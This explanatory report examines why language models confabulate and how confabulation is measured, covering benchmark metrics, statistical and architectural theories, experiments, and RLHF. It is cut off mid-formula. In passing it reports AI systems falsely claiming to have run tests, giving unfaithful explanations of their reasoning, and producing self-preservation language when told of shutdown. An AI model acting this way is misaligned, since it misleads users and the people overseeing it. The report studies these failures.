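# Do behavioural training and display methods reduce confabulation in language models?

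## What is confabulation in a language model, and how is it measured?

Confabulation in a language model is false or baseless content that the model presents as fact. A chatbot may cite a court ruling that doesn't exist, report a test it never ran, or explain an answer by steps that played no part in producing it. The word implies no intent to deceive. Confabulated text usually has the same fluent tone as a correct answer, which is a large part of why people miss it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages after the airline's support chatbot wrongly told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee the Australian government had paid for a report containing nonexistent academic sources and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

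Developers have mostly relied on two kinds of remedy, behavioural training and display methods. Behavioural training rewards or penalises a model's outputs without prescribing the internal process that produces them. Display methods show the user something to help them judge an answer, such as the model's written reasoning, a confidence mark, a list of sources or a heatmap of the words that most influenced the computation. Some researchers instead favour structural changes to the architecture or the surrounding system, which make a claim depend on a check or source outside the model's learned patterns of response. A reported improvement can mean that the model states fewer falsehoods, that it declines more questions or that readers catch more of its errors, and a single headline figure is rarely enough to distinguish these effects.

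### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A two-hundred-word answer takes a few hundred of these steps.

No step in that loop involves looking up a fact. When the model gives the year of a treaty, right or wrong, it generates the year using its parameters, the numbers set by training. Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers on different runs, most often when the model spreads its probability over many candidates. Many products add a search engine or a database and insert the results into the text that the model continues.

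Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a large corpus. A training program repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly. The pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, since it may follow a question with another question. Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model responds. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce responses that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. It also includes reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programs.

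A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Users can prompt a model to write one, and developers now train models to do so. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so this text can change the answer that follows. Companies offer many models with several effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. Testers list the "medium", "high" and "max" versions of a model separately because their scores differ.

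### Three kinds of confabulation

The most familiar kind of confabulation is a false statement about the world. One user asked ChatGPT about "Harold Coward's idea of dynamic canonicity". Coward is a real scholar of religion, but the question was a trick. ChatGPT credited him with a nonexistent book, *Dynamic Canonicity: A Model for Biblical and Theological Interpretation*, and kept asserting that the book existed when the user pressed. A reader can catch an error like this by checking a library catalogue.

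Published sources cannot be used to identify false claims about the model's own actions or inputs. For example, a coding assistant may report that it ran the test suite and that every test passed when the log contains no test run, or a model may summarise an attachment that failed to upload. Such a claim may be true by luck (perhaps the tests would have passed), but only the record of the session can show that it had no basis.

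False accounts of the model's own reasoning are the hardest to check. For example, a user may add to a multiple-choice question that a professor favours option B. The model picks B and justifies it with an argument from the subject matter. When an experimenter deletes the remark and asks again, the model picks C. The remark changed the answer, but the explanation didn't mention it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. An explanation can be unfaithful even when B is the right option and every sentence in the argument is true, so somebody has to experiment on the model to find the fault.

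"Confabulation" is a medical term for a memory error found in some patients with brain damage or dementia, who confidently describe events that never happened, without intending to mislead. It is a common symptom of Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder caused by thiamine deficiency, usually after years of heavy drinking. In one study, Korsakoff's patients confabulated when the appropriate answer was "I don't know". Language models do something very similar, but the similarity is not evidence about whether they have memories or beliefs in the sense that patients do. "Hallucination", the more common word in AI, fits less well because it suggests false perception. Critics also object that it presents plain errors as quirks of a mind. This report uses it only in the names of certain metrics.

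In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random draw. By this definition, a model confabulates if it gives seven different birth years for a minor painter in ten attempts, but not if it gives the same wrong year all ten times, perhaps because its training text repeated a mistake. Both cases count as confabulation in the broad sense. The distinction matters because their detection method, semantic entropy, measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary, so it misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

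### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

Testers have measured false statements about the world far more than the other kinds, since a short question with a known answer is easy to grade. A widely used test is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models work without search or other tools. They are told that they should answer only if confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

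A second AI model then sorts each reply into one of four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that the exact value would need to be checked in a table, the reply is classed as not attempted.

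Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, and let *N* be their sum. The usual measures follow from these counts:

- Accuracy is *c*/*N*, the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The error rate is *i*/*N*, the share of all questions that draw a wrong answer.
- Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. Its rate is *a*/*N*.
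- Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers instead of abstaining, (*c* + *p* + *i*)/*N*.
- The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), the wrong answers divided by all answers that are not correct.
- The net score is 100 × (*c* − *i*)/*N*. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

Accuracy and the error rate are percentages of all questions, while the hallucination rate is a percentage of only the questions that the model failed to get right. A hallucination rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions and either declined or gave a nearly correct answer to the rest. It does not mean that half of all the model's answers are false.

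If *A* is accuracy and *H* is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the error rate is *H*(1 − *A*) and the net score is 100 × [*A* − *H*(1 − *A*)]. Any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score therefore determine the third, which is useful because announcements often omit one.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated or implied confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a model marks a hundred answers "80% sure" and about eighty are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. A well-calibrated model can still know little. A model that gets 60% of questions right and reports 60% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated overall, but its reports don't help a reader pick out the wrong answers. AA-Omniscience tests calibration more crudely, by whether the model answers where it is likely to be right and declines where it is not, rather than by grading stated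 percentages.

### What the current scores mean

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public and correcting faulty ones. The new version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies a single pass through them, again without tools. Models score an average of two points lower on the new version, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported at its launch, so results on the two versions are roughly comparable.

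In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had both the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is accuracy minus the error rate, so the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly. The hallucination rate is the error rate divided by the share of questions not answered correctly, here 12% divided by 21%, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded to whole numbers, the actual rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. The error rate cannot exceed the hallucination rate, so Carbon at that setting answered at most four or five questions in a hundred wrongly, whatever its accuracy.

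*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports an accuracy of 58%, a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54 for Carbon at high effort. These figures are consistent, allowing for rounding, because 11% of the remaining 42 points is a little under 5, and subtracting that from 58 gives between 53 and 54. The announcement also gives figures for Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, and for Claude Opus 5.5. In the table, a tilde marks a number calculated from the published ones, and counts are per hundred questions. "Wrong share" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all right and wrong answers, which is close to how often a user who receives a definite answer will find it wrong.

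| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Wrong share | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | ~12 | ~9 | ~13% | ~57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ~65 | ~17 | ~17 | ~21% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | ~4.5 | ~37 | ~7% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | ~2 | ~50 | ~4% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate in the table and also the most knowledge. This is partly because the rate is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus declined questions, so it rises when a model learns the answers to questions it used to decline. Suppose a model gets 60 questions in a hundred right, gets 12 wrong and declines 28. Its hallucination rate is 12/40, or 30%. If further training supplies the answers to 19 of the questions it declined and changes nothing else, it gets 79 right, gets 12 wrong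 and declines 9. Its rate nearly doubles to 12/21, or 57%, although it gives no more wrong answers than before.

Choosing the model with the lower hallucination rate can mean getting more false statements. Claude Opus 5.5 has a lower hallucination rate than Claude Fable 5.2, 50% against roughly 57%, but it gives about 17 wrong answers per hundred questions, while Fable 5.2 gives about 12.

Models also differ in how readily they answer when they are unsure. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in the older version of the test. Its accuracy was 67.2%, then a record, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, and its hallucination rate was 72.6%, compared with 63.6%. This means the newer model gave about 23.8 wrong answers per hundred questions and the older one 22.0. Correct and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the net scores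 were level. Whether that counts as progress depends on how much harm a wrong answer does to the person who gets it. The net score subtracts one point for an error and nothing for declining, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is better than even. That threshold is presumably too low for uses such as pharmacy.

Claude Opus 5 also scored seven points higher on the test than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Carbon too has a higher hallucination rate than Argon, but the tradeoff looks much better, with ten more correct answers per hundred questions and two or three more wrong ones.

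A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. They note that no real model came near this, as the lowest attempt rate was 42%. Very small models have since come closer. On an earlier snapshot of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) observed in June that accuracy rises strongly with size among models whose parameter counts are public, so a model that small almost certainly achieved its 1% by declining nearly everything it could not answer, which would have been most of the test. Declining in such cases is good behaviour, and it may be exactly what is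 wanted in a system that can pass hard questions to a search tool, but it is little use to someone who needs the answer from the model itself.

Accuracy alone is also inadequate, because a wrong answer and an honest refusal score the same. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy in the 2025 tests, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. That works out at 49 wrong answers per hundred questions, more than it got right. Artificial Analysis now includes accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model ability, with accuracy weighted twice as heavily. Reporting the error rate and coverage alongside them would help more, since together they show whether false statements fell because the model got more answers right or because it answered fewer questions.

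Apparent progress also depends on the choice of measure. Between GPT-5, one of the leading models of late 2025, and Fable 5.2, the leading model of December 2026, the hallucination rate fell from 81% to about 57%, which looks like a modest gain. The error rate fell from about 49% to about 12%, so the newer model made about a quarter as many false statements on this kind of test. The models come from different companies and answered slightly different question sets, but the drop in error rate is far too large for those differences to explain.

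None of these percentages carries over directly to everyday use. The questions are deliberately hard, so a person asking about ordinary matters should meet fewer errors. But the test also includes an instruction to decline when unsure, which few people add to their questions. Some scores also describe a system more than a single model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, a safety filter rerouted about 8% of tasks across its whole index, mostly scientific questions, to another Claude model, and the leaderboard entry for Fable 5.2 carries a similar "fallback" label. AA-Omniscience also covers only false statements about the world, so a model could score 100 on it and still report tests that it never ran.

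Display methods need different measures, based on how readers respond. In the basic experiment, researchers show readers a mix of right and wrong outputs, with and without the display, and record which ones they accept. The main measures are the share of wrong outputs that readers reject and the share of right outputs that they reject. A warning label that made people distrust everything would raise both shares without helping them tell true answers from false ones, and it would leave the model's error rate unchanged.

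## Why do language models confabulate?

Researchers disagree about why language models confabulate, and the two leading explanations differ on how much training can help. The statistical explanation is that a pretrained model produces falsehoods because its training text contains too little information to separate true statements from plausible false ones. If so, later training can fix much of the problem by getting the model to decline to answer. The structural explanation is that the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, has no operation that checks whether a statement is true. If so, training may make confabulation rarer, but only a check outside the model can stop it.

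### From generating text to judging it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech set out the statistical account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

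Large models rarely misspell words or leave brackets open, so a theory of confabulation has to explain why they get facts such as birthdays wrong. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares this to sorting photographs of pets. Given millions of labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but however good it is, it can't learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph, because no pattern connects the two.

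Kalai and colleagues make this precise by relating two tasks, generating a text and judging whether a text is valid. Take a finite set of plausible texts, and divide it into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. Assume that the training distribution, the larger body of text from which the corpus is a sample, contains only valid texts. Now set a test in which half the items come from that distribution and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take the test, because it gives every text a probability. If the probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, count the model as judging the text valid, and otherwise as judging it invalid. The theorem is then:

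*R* ≥ 2*M* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

- *R* is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- *M* is the share of test items that the model misjudges.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- *δ* measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to the same texts.

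The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the misjudged texts are errors classified as valid. Each has a weight of 1/(2|*E*|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, over twice that weight. Below the threshold, the misjudged texts are valid ones to which the model assigns too little probability. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so valid texts can account for only a little of that total, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest falls on errors.

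The bound can be close to the actual error rate. Suppose the training sample omits one person's birthday and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as invalid. This is correct for every date except the true one, which makes up half the test, so *M* is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

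Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small. If the model gave its high-probability texts too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training would push it to make that change. A small *δ* is a weak form of calibration, because a model could achieve it by giving every plausible text the same probability, without distinguishing true texts from false ones.

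The argument covers any model that fits the distribution of its training text, including models that aren't transformers or don't produce text one word at a time. The theorem already assumes that this text is perfectly accurate, so accurate training text wouldn't be enough to prevent errors. Real corpora contain mistakes, which should lead to more errors.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem's best-known consequence is for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A base model, which has had only pretraining, should get questions about them wrong at a rate of at least roughly the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

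The seen-once rate is the number of people whose birthday is mentioned once divided by the total number of birthday mentions, not the number of people. If the training data contain 1,000 birthday mentions, with 200 people mentioned once and 80 people mentioned ten times each, the rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, although 200 of the 280 people, or 71%, appear only once. The predicted error rate likewise weights each question by how often the fact appears in the training text, so questions about famous people count for more.

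The 20% seen-once rate estimates how much the training data left out, not how many of the people it saw once the model will forget. It relies on a method Alan Turing devised, which uses the share of observations that have occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If a collector nets 1,000 butterflies and 200 are the only specimens of their species, roughly one in five of the next catch should belong to a species not yet in the collection. Similarly, about one in five birthday questions should concern somebody missing from the training data, and the model can only guess the answers to those.

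The full theorem subtracts three corrections from the seen-once rate. For *n* training examples and birthdays in a fixed format, they are 2/364, (35 + 6 ln *n*)/√*n* and *δ*. With perfect calibration and a seen-once rate of 20%, the error rate must be at least about 19% for a billion examples, but the minimum drops to about 8% for a million. The familiar version of the claim therefore holds only for large collections of facts. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated learner can get its error rate down to about the seen-once rate, so the bound can't be raised much.

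The theorem fits some kinds of confabulation better than others. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, and the seen-once rate for capitals is close to zero. The theorem predicts confabulation about one-off details, such as those in obituaries or the minutes of town meetings. It fits invented citations less well. Few references should appear only once, because authors, publishers and libraries repeat the details of a book or article in many places, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

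Letter counting is a clearer example of a poor model. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. The failure came from how the model handled the word, so more examples of rare facts would not have helped.

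Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the seen-once relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the seen-once rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This share rose only about half as much as the seen-once rate because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

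They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and deliberately made them less calibrated by repeating some examples. For T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40% without reducing accuracy on direct questions. This supports the theorem's implication that a less calibrated model can confabulate less. But the same late repetition increased false statements in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced false statements in those models by 8–10%. The theorem gives a lower bound on errors but doesn't predict how any particular way of disturbing calibration will affect them.

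### Why a model that can decline escapes the bound

In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala points out that a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood. The inequality still holds for such a model, but it no longer guarantees any errors. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, while the training text gives it far less, so *δ* is nearly 1 and cancels the other terms. The inequality also guarantees fewer errors for a useful model that answers what it can and declines the rest, because *δ* rises by about a point for every percentage point of wrong answers that the model replaces with "I don't know".

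This kind of miscalibration is harmless, because *δ* measures departure from the training text, and a model can depart from that text while stating its own confidence honestly and accurately. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the corpus wouldn't have the same effect, because a base model copies how often writers say "I don't know". Writers say it when they don't know the answer themselves, which has little to do with what the model failed to learn.

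Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that confabulation is inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system would never confabulate if it combined a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers and responded "I don't know" to anything else. Post-training can move a model in this direction, and Vempala sees no reason in principle why it couldn't bring the error rate to zero. They think it hasn't done so largely because the usual grading rules reward guessing.

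The theorem has other limits. It assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text. "Valid" also doesn't always mean "true". In an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the document distribution contains. As *Innovation* (2026) notes, a model trained on Wikipedia would then be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The birthday case concerns facts about the world, so it gives no estimate of how often a model will report a test that it never ran.

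### The structural account

The structural account starts from attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to get attention weights, which set how much each earlier token's value contributes to the next step of the computation. Attention brings in whatever the learned associations make relevant, and no step checks that material against the world.

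In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) explain confabulation by describing the transformer as a "coherence engine". It must always produce another token, attention favours text that fits the context, and pretraining rewards resemblance to human writing. Fine-tuning then adds pressure to give a complete answer. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that people's understanding is grounded in time, mood and practical concern, whereas tokens in a model relate only to other tokens. If a prompt says that Aristotle learned from Galileo about the motion of the heavens, a model may explain how this shaped Aristotle's philosophy, because the two names occur in similar discussions. A person who knows the history would see that Aristotle died long before Galileo was born. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that current leading models are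 less likely to make this mistake, but attribute the improvement to filters and added training that leave the architecture unchanged.

In a later paper, *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), they turned the theory against the statistical account. Their rebuttal has four steps:

1. Calling an output a guess implies that the model could have withheld it. A transformer can only continue the text.
2. A low token probability means that the training text contained few similar patterns. It is not a state of knowing that one doesn't know.
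3. Rewards for declining therefore teach another verbal habit, which appears in contexts that resemble the training examples and fails elsewhere.
4. Since no reward changes how attention or next-token prediction works, confabulation belongs to the architecture, and only an outside check can eliminate it.

The first step is weak because a system that must always continue can still decline by producing the tokens "I don't know". Step three includes this concession. Whether a trained model can decline in the right places is an empirical question, and the evidence is against the strong version of the claim. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and only about 2% incorrectly. If it had chosen at random which questions to decline, that ratio would imply that it could answer about 96% of the questions correctly, far above the record of 79%. Argon must have been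 declining mainly where it would have been wrong. It makes no difference to the person reading the answer whether the signal it used is called "knowledge of ignorance" or "statistical density".

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that a learned signal will work on unfamiliar questions, and two answers in a hundred were still wrong.

### What the structural papers tested

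The theory in the structural papers goes well beyond what their experiments support. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* presents seven prompts to GPT-4, each with an output that fits a category from Heidegger. One prompt places a flashlight in a drawer and batteries on a shelf, and the model answers that the flashlight is on the shelf. These examples illustrate such errors but don't measure how often they occur.

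The same paper reports an experiment in which twelve models were told that they would be shut down, ten times in each of three versions. When a fictional history of reasoning came first, ten of the twelve produced more language about self-preservation. A disclaimer that the model had no self or goals reduced such language in most of them. The result shows that context affects what a model writes. Every model was a transformer, so the experiment can't show that the transformer architecture was the cause.

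*Incentives or Ontology?* adds no new experiment and relies on its authors' tests of the Licensing Oracle, a system that blocks any claim it cannot match to a database. The Oracle's success does not rule out the incentive account, because a database can stop false claims whether or not training could also have done so.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make the only comparison that bears on training models to decline, in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, on questions about American rivers, replacing its wrong answers in the training data with "I don't know". Of the resulting refusals, 56.7% were appropriate. The paper describes this as barely better than chance, but a model that refused at random would score the share of questions that deserved a refusal, which need not be 50%. Accuracy also fell from 16.7%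 to 8.6%, and another version trained only to recall the facts did just as badly, which suggests that the fine-tuning itself went poorly. Each figure comes from a single run. More importantly, the experiment did not test the remedy that *Incentives or Ontology?* rejects, which is a reward that penalises wrong answers more than refusals.

A fair test of the structural account would change the architecture and hold the training data fixed. *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier hint of the answer by comparing attention-based models with recurrent ones, which process text by updating a running internal state. Both kinds hallucinated, but in different situations.

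### Replacing attention

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, ran a more controlled comparison, using five pairs of models from two families, Pythia and Mamba, ranging from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia models use attention, which looks back at each earlier token, while Mamba models use a state-space design, which carries forward a compressed summary of the text. Both families were trained on the same corpus, split into tokens in the same way. All were base models, with no training to follow instructions or decline to answer.

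The first test measured plain recall. The largest Pythia and the largest Mamba each answered 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short, mostly obscure factual questions. Two annotators graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Each model got three right, and both gave false answers to the same 182 questions. Mamba's lack of attention made no visible difference, as the statistical account would predict. But the scores were so close to zero that the test could have missed a modest effect.

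The second test measured how models respond when the input contains a falsehood. The researchers took 111 facts, about half national capitals and the rest chemical symbols, currencies, authors, painters and planets. They hid a false version of each, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", among unrelated true sentences. The texts had 9 or 31 lines, and the false line came first, in the middle or last, which made 666 trials per model. The researchers also asked about each fact without a text, to find out which facts a model already knew. They then asked with the true statement in the text, to check that the model could find the line.

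The table gives the results for the four larger pairs with 31-line texts. The last column covers only facts that both models had given correctly without a text.

| Pythia / Mamba pair | Facts known without a text, of 111 | Repeated the planted falsehood | Repeated it on facts both knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 41 / 54 | 94.6% / 50.8% | 80 / 28 of 87 trials |
| 1B / 790M | 27 / 97 | 97.3% / 70.9% | 73 / 40 of 78 |
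| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 / 105 | 96.4% / 29.4% | 235 / 63 of 243 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 / 103 | 95.5% / 76.3% | 264 / 210 of 279 |

Pythia repeated the falsehood more often than Mamba in all four pairs. Across both text lengths, the largest Pythia repeated it in 650 of 666 trials and the largest Mamba in 566, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰). Three Qwen2.5 models and SmolLM2, which also use attention, repeated it in at least 98.8% of the longer texts. The smallest Pythia and Mamba often failed to find the planted line even when it was true, so Sadi and colleagues drew no conclusion from that pair.

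Failure to read the text can't alone explain Mamba's lower rate. When the planted statement was true and the model hadn't known the fact, the 790M Mamba gave the planted answer in all 14 cases and the 2.8B Mamba in seven of eight. The gap also remains on facts that both models knew, so it isn't explained by Mamba knowing more facts. Mamba kept to its own answer most often on strong associations, such as that between *Pride and Prejudice* and Jane Austen. How often it did so followed no clear trend with size, and in an easier pilot with nine-line texts the largest Mamba repeated every planted falsehood, as Pythia did.

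Sadi and colleagues instructed the models to answer using only what the text said, and the question began "According to the text", so "Sydney" was the correct answer to the question as worded, and a model that replied "Canberra" was not following the instruction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these attention models copy from their context more consistently, but weaker evidence that attention causes confabulation. The two families also differ in more than attention, and the study tested no model above three billion parameters. Still, in products that insert search results into a prompt, a false passage may override a fact that the model would otherwise have given correctly.

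### Replacing the first error

According to the structural account, left-to-right generation also contributes to confabulation, because one false statement can lead to more. In a common version of this idea, the model had the right answer available, but the words it had already generated kept it from giving that answer.

Sadi and colleagues tested this in a second study with three instruction-tuned models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B (which reasons before answering) and the smaller ALLaM-2-7B. From 600 answers to SimpleQA questions, they selected 111 in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then based at least one further claim on it. ALLaM produced 72 of these. One question was who developed Japan's first arc lamp. GPT-OSS named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and the city of a demonstration. The researchers replaced the wrong name with the right one, Ichisuke Fujioka, removed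 everything after it, and let the model continue. In a separate run, they inserted a different wrong name, Shoichi Tanaka. They also asked each question again without showing the model its earlier answer.

Inserting the correct fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%. The average number of later false claims fell from 1.70 to 0.75, and the continuations were about as long as before. The controls contradict the trapped-truth idea, even though these reductions appear to support it strongly. Inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well, with 60.8% of continuations free of further errors, against 54.6% with the correct fact, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). When asked afresh, the models answered only two of the 111 questions correctly.

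Some of the improvement may also come from how the researchers chose the answers. They picked ones that already contained further claims built on an error, so almost any change to the opening could have reduced the number of such claims. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the later claims may have been separate inventions that a new opening happened to make less likely. A control that reworded the opening but kept the original wrong fact would have helped to settle this. The questions were also obscure, whereas earlier experiments used facts that the models knew. Those experiments found that models defend a wrong answer with claims that they reject when asked separately, so they may still do this when they know the facts.

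The evidence therefore supports only part of the structural account. Attention strongly affects whether a falsehood in the input reaches the output, and an early error affects what follows it. But removing attention did not improve recall, and on obscure questions the first error came from missing knowledge. In a separate evaluation of five open-weight models, the same research group found that the models wrongly answered 65.5% of questions from niche fields and 43.3% of general ones, which also fits the statistical account. A model that lacks a fact and has no outside source can avoid a false answer only by declining to answer, and the remaining dispute is over how reliably training can teach it when to decline.

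## Does training on human preferences reduce confabulation?

Training on human preferences has had mixed effects on confabulation. InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, made up less information than the model it was trained from. Later experiments showed that the training can make wrong answers more persuasive without making right answers more common. Both results are consistent with training that rewards the answers people prefer.

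### How RLHF works

OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from its pretrained model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked sets of four to nine model answers. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
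3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model to raise its scores.

The reward model gives each answer a number, *r*. Its training assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer *A* to answer *B* is:

*P*(*A* over *B*) = 1/(1 + exp(−[*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)]))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of one point predicts that 73% of raters will choose the higher-scoring answer. The third step then looks for the model *π* that maximises:

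average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's answer and *π*₀ is the fine-tuned model from the first step. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from those of *π*₀, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The reward model is reliable only on answers like those it trained on, so without the penalty the new model could move towards strange text that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

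This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

*π*₁(*y*|*x*) = *π*₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. For any two answers to a prompt, ideal training therefore multiplies the odds of one over the other by exp(reward gap/*β*). Suppose the starting model answers an obscure question with "I don't know" 60% of the time and an invented date 40% of the time. If the date's reward is one point higher and *β* is 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the trained model gives the date 83% of the time. If the date's reward is one point lower, the trained model gives it 8% of the time.

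Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives *r* = *β* log(*π*₁/*π*₀) + *β* log *Z*(*x*). The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore express the raters' preferences through the model's own probabilities. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, DPO minimises:

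−log *σ*(*β* log[*π*(*w*|*x*)/*π*₀(*w*|*x*)] − *β* log[*π*(*l*|*x*)/*π*₀(*l*|*x*)])

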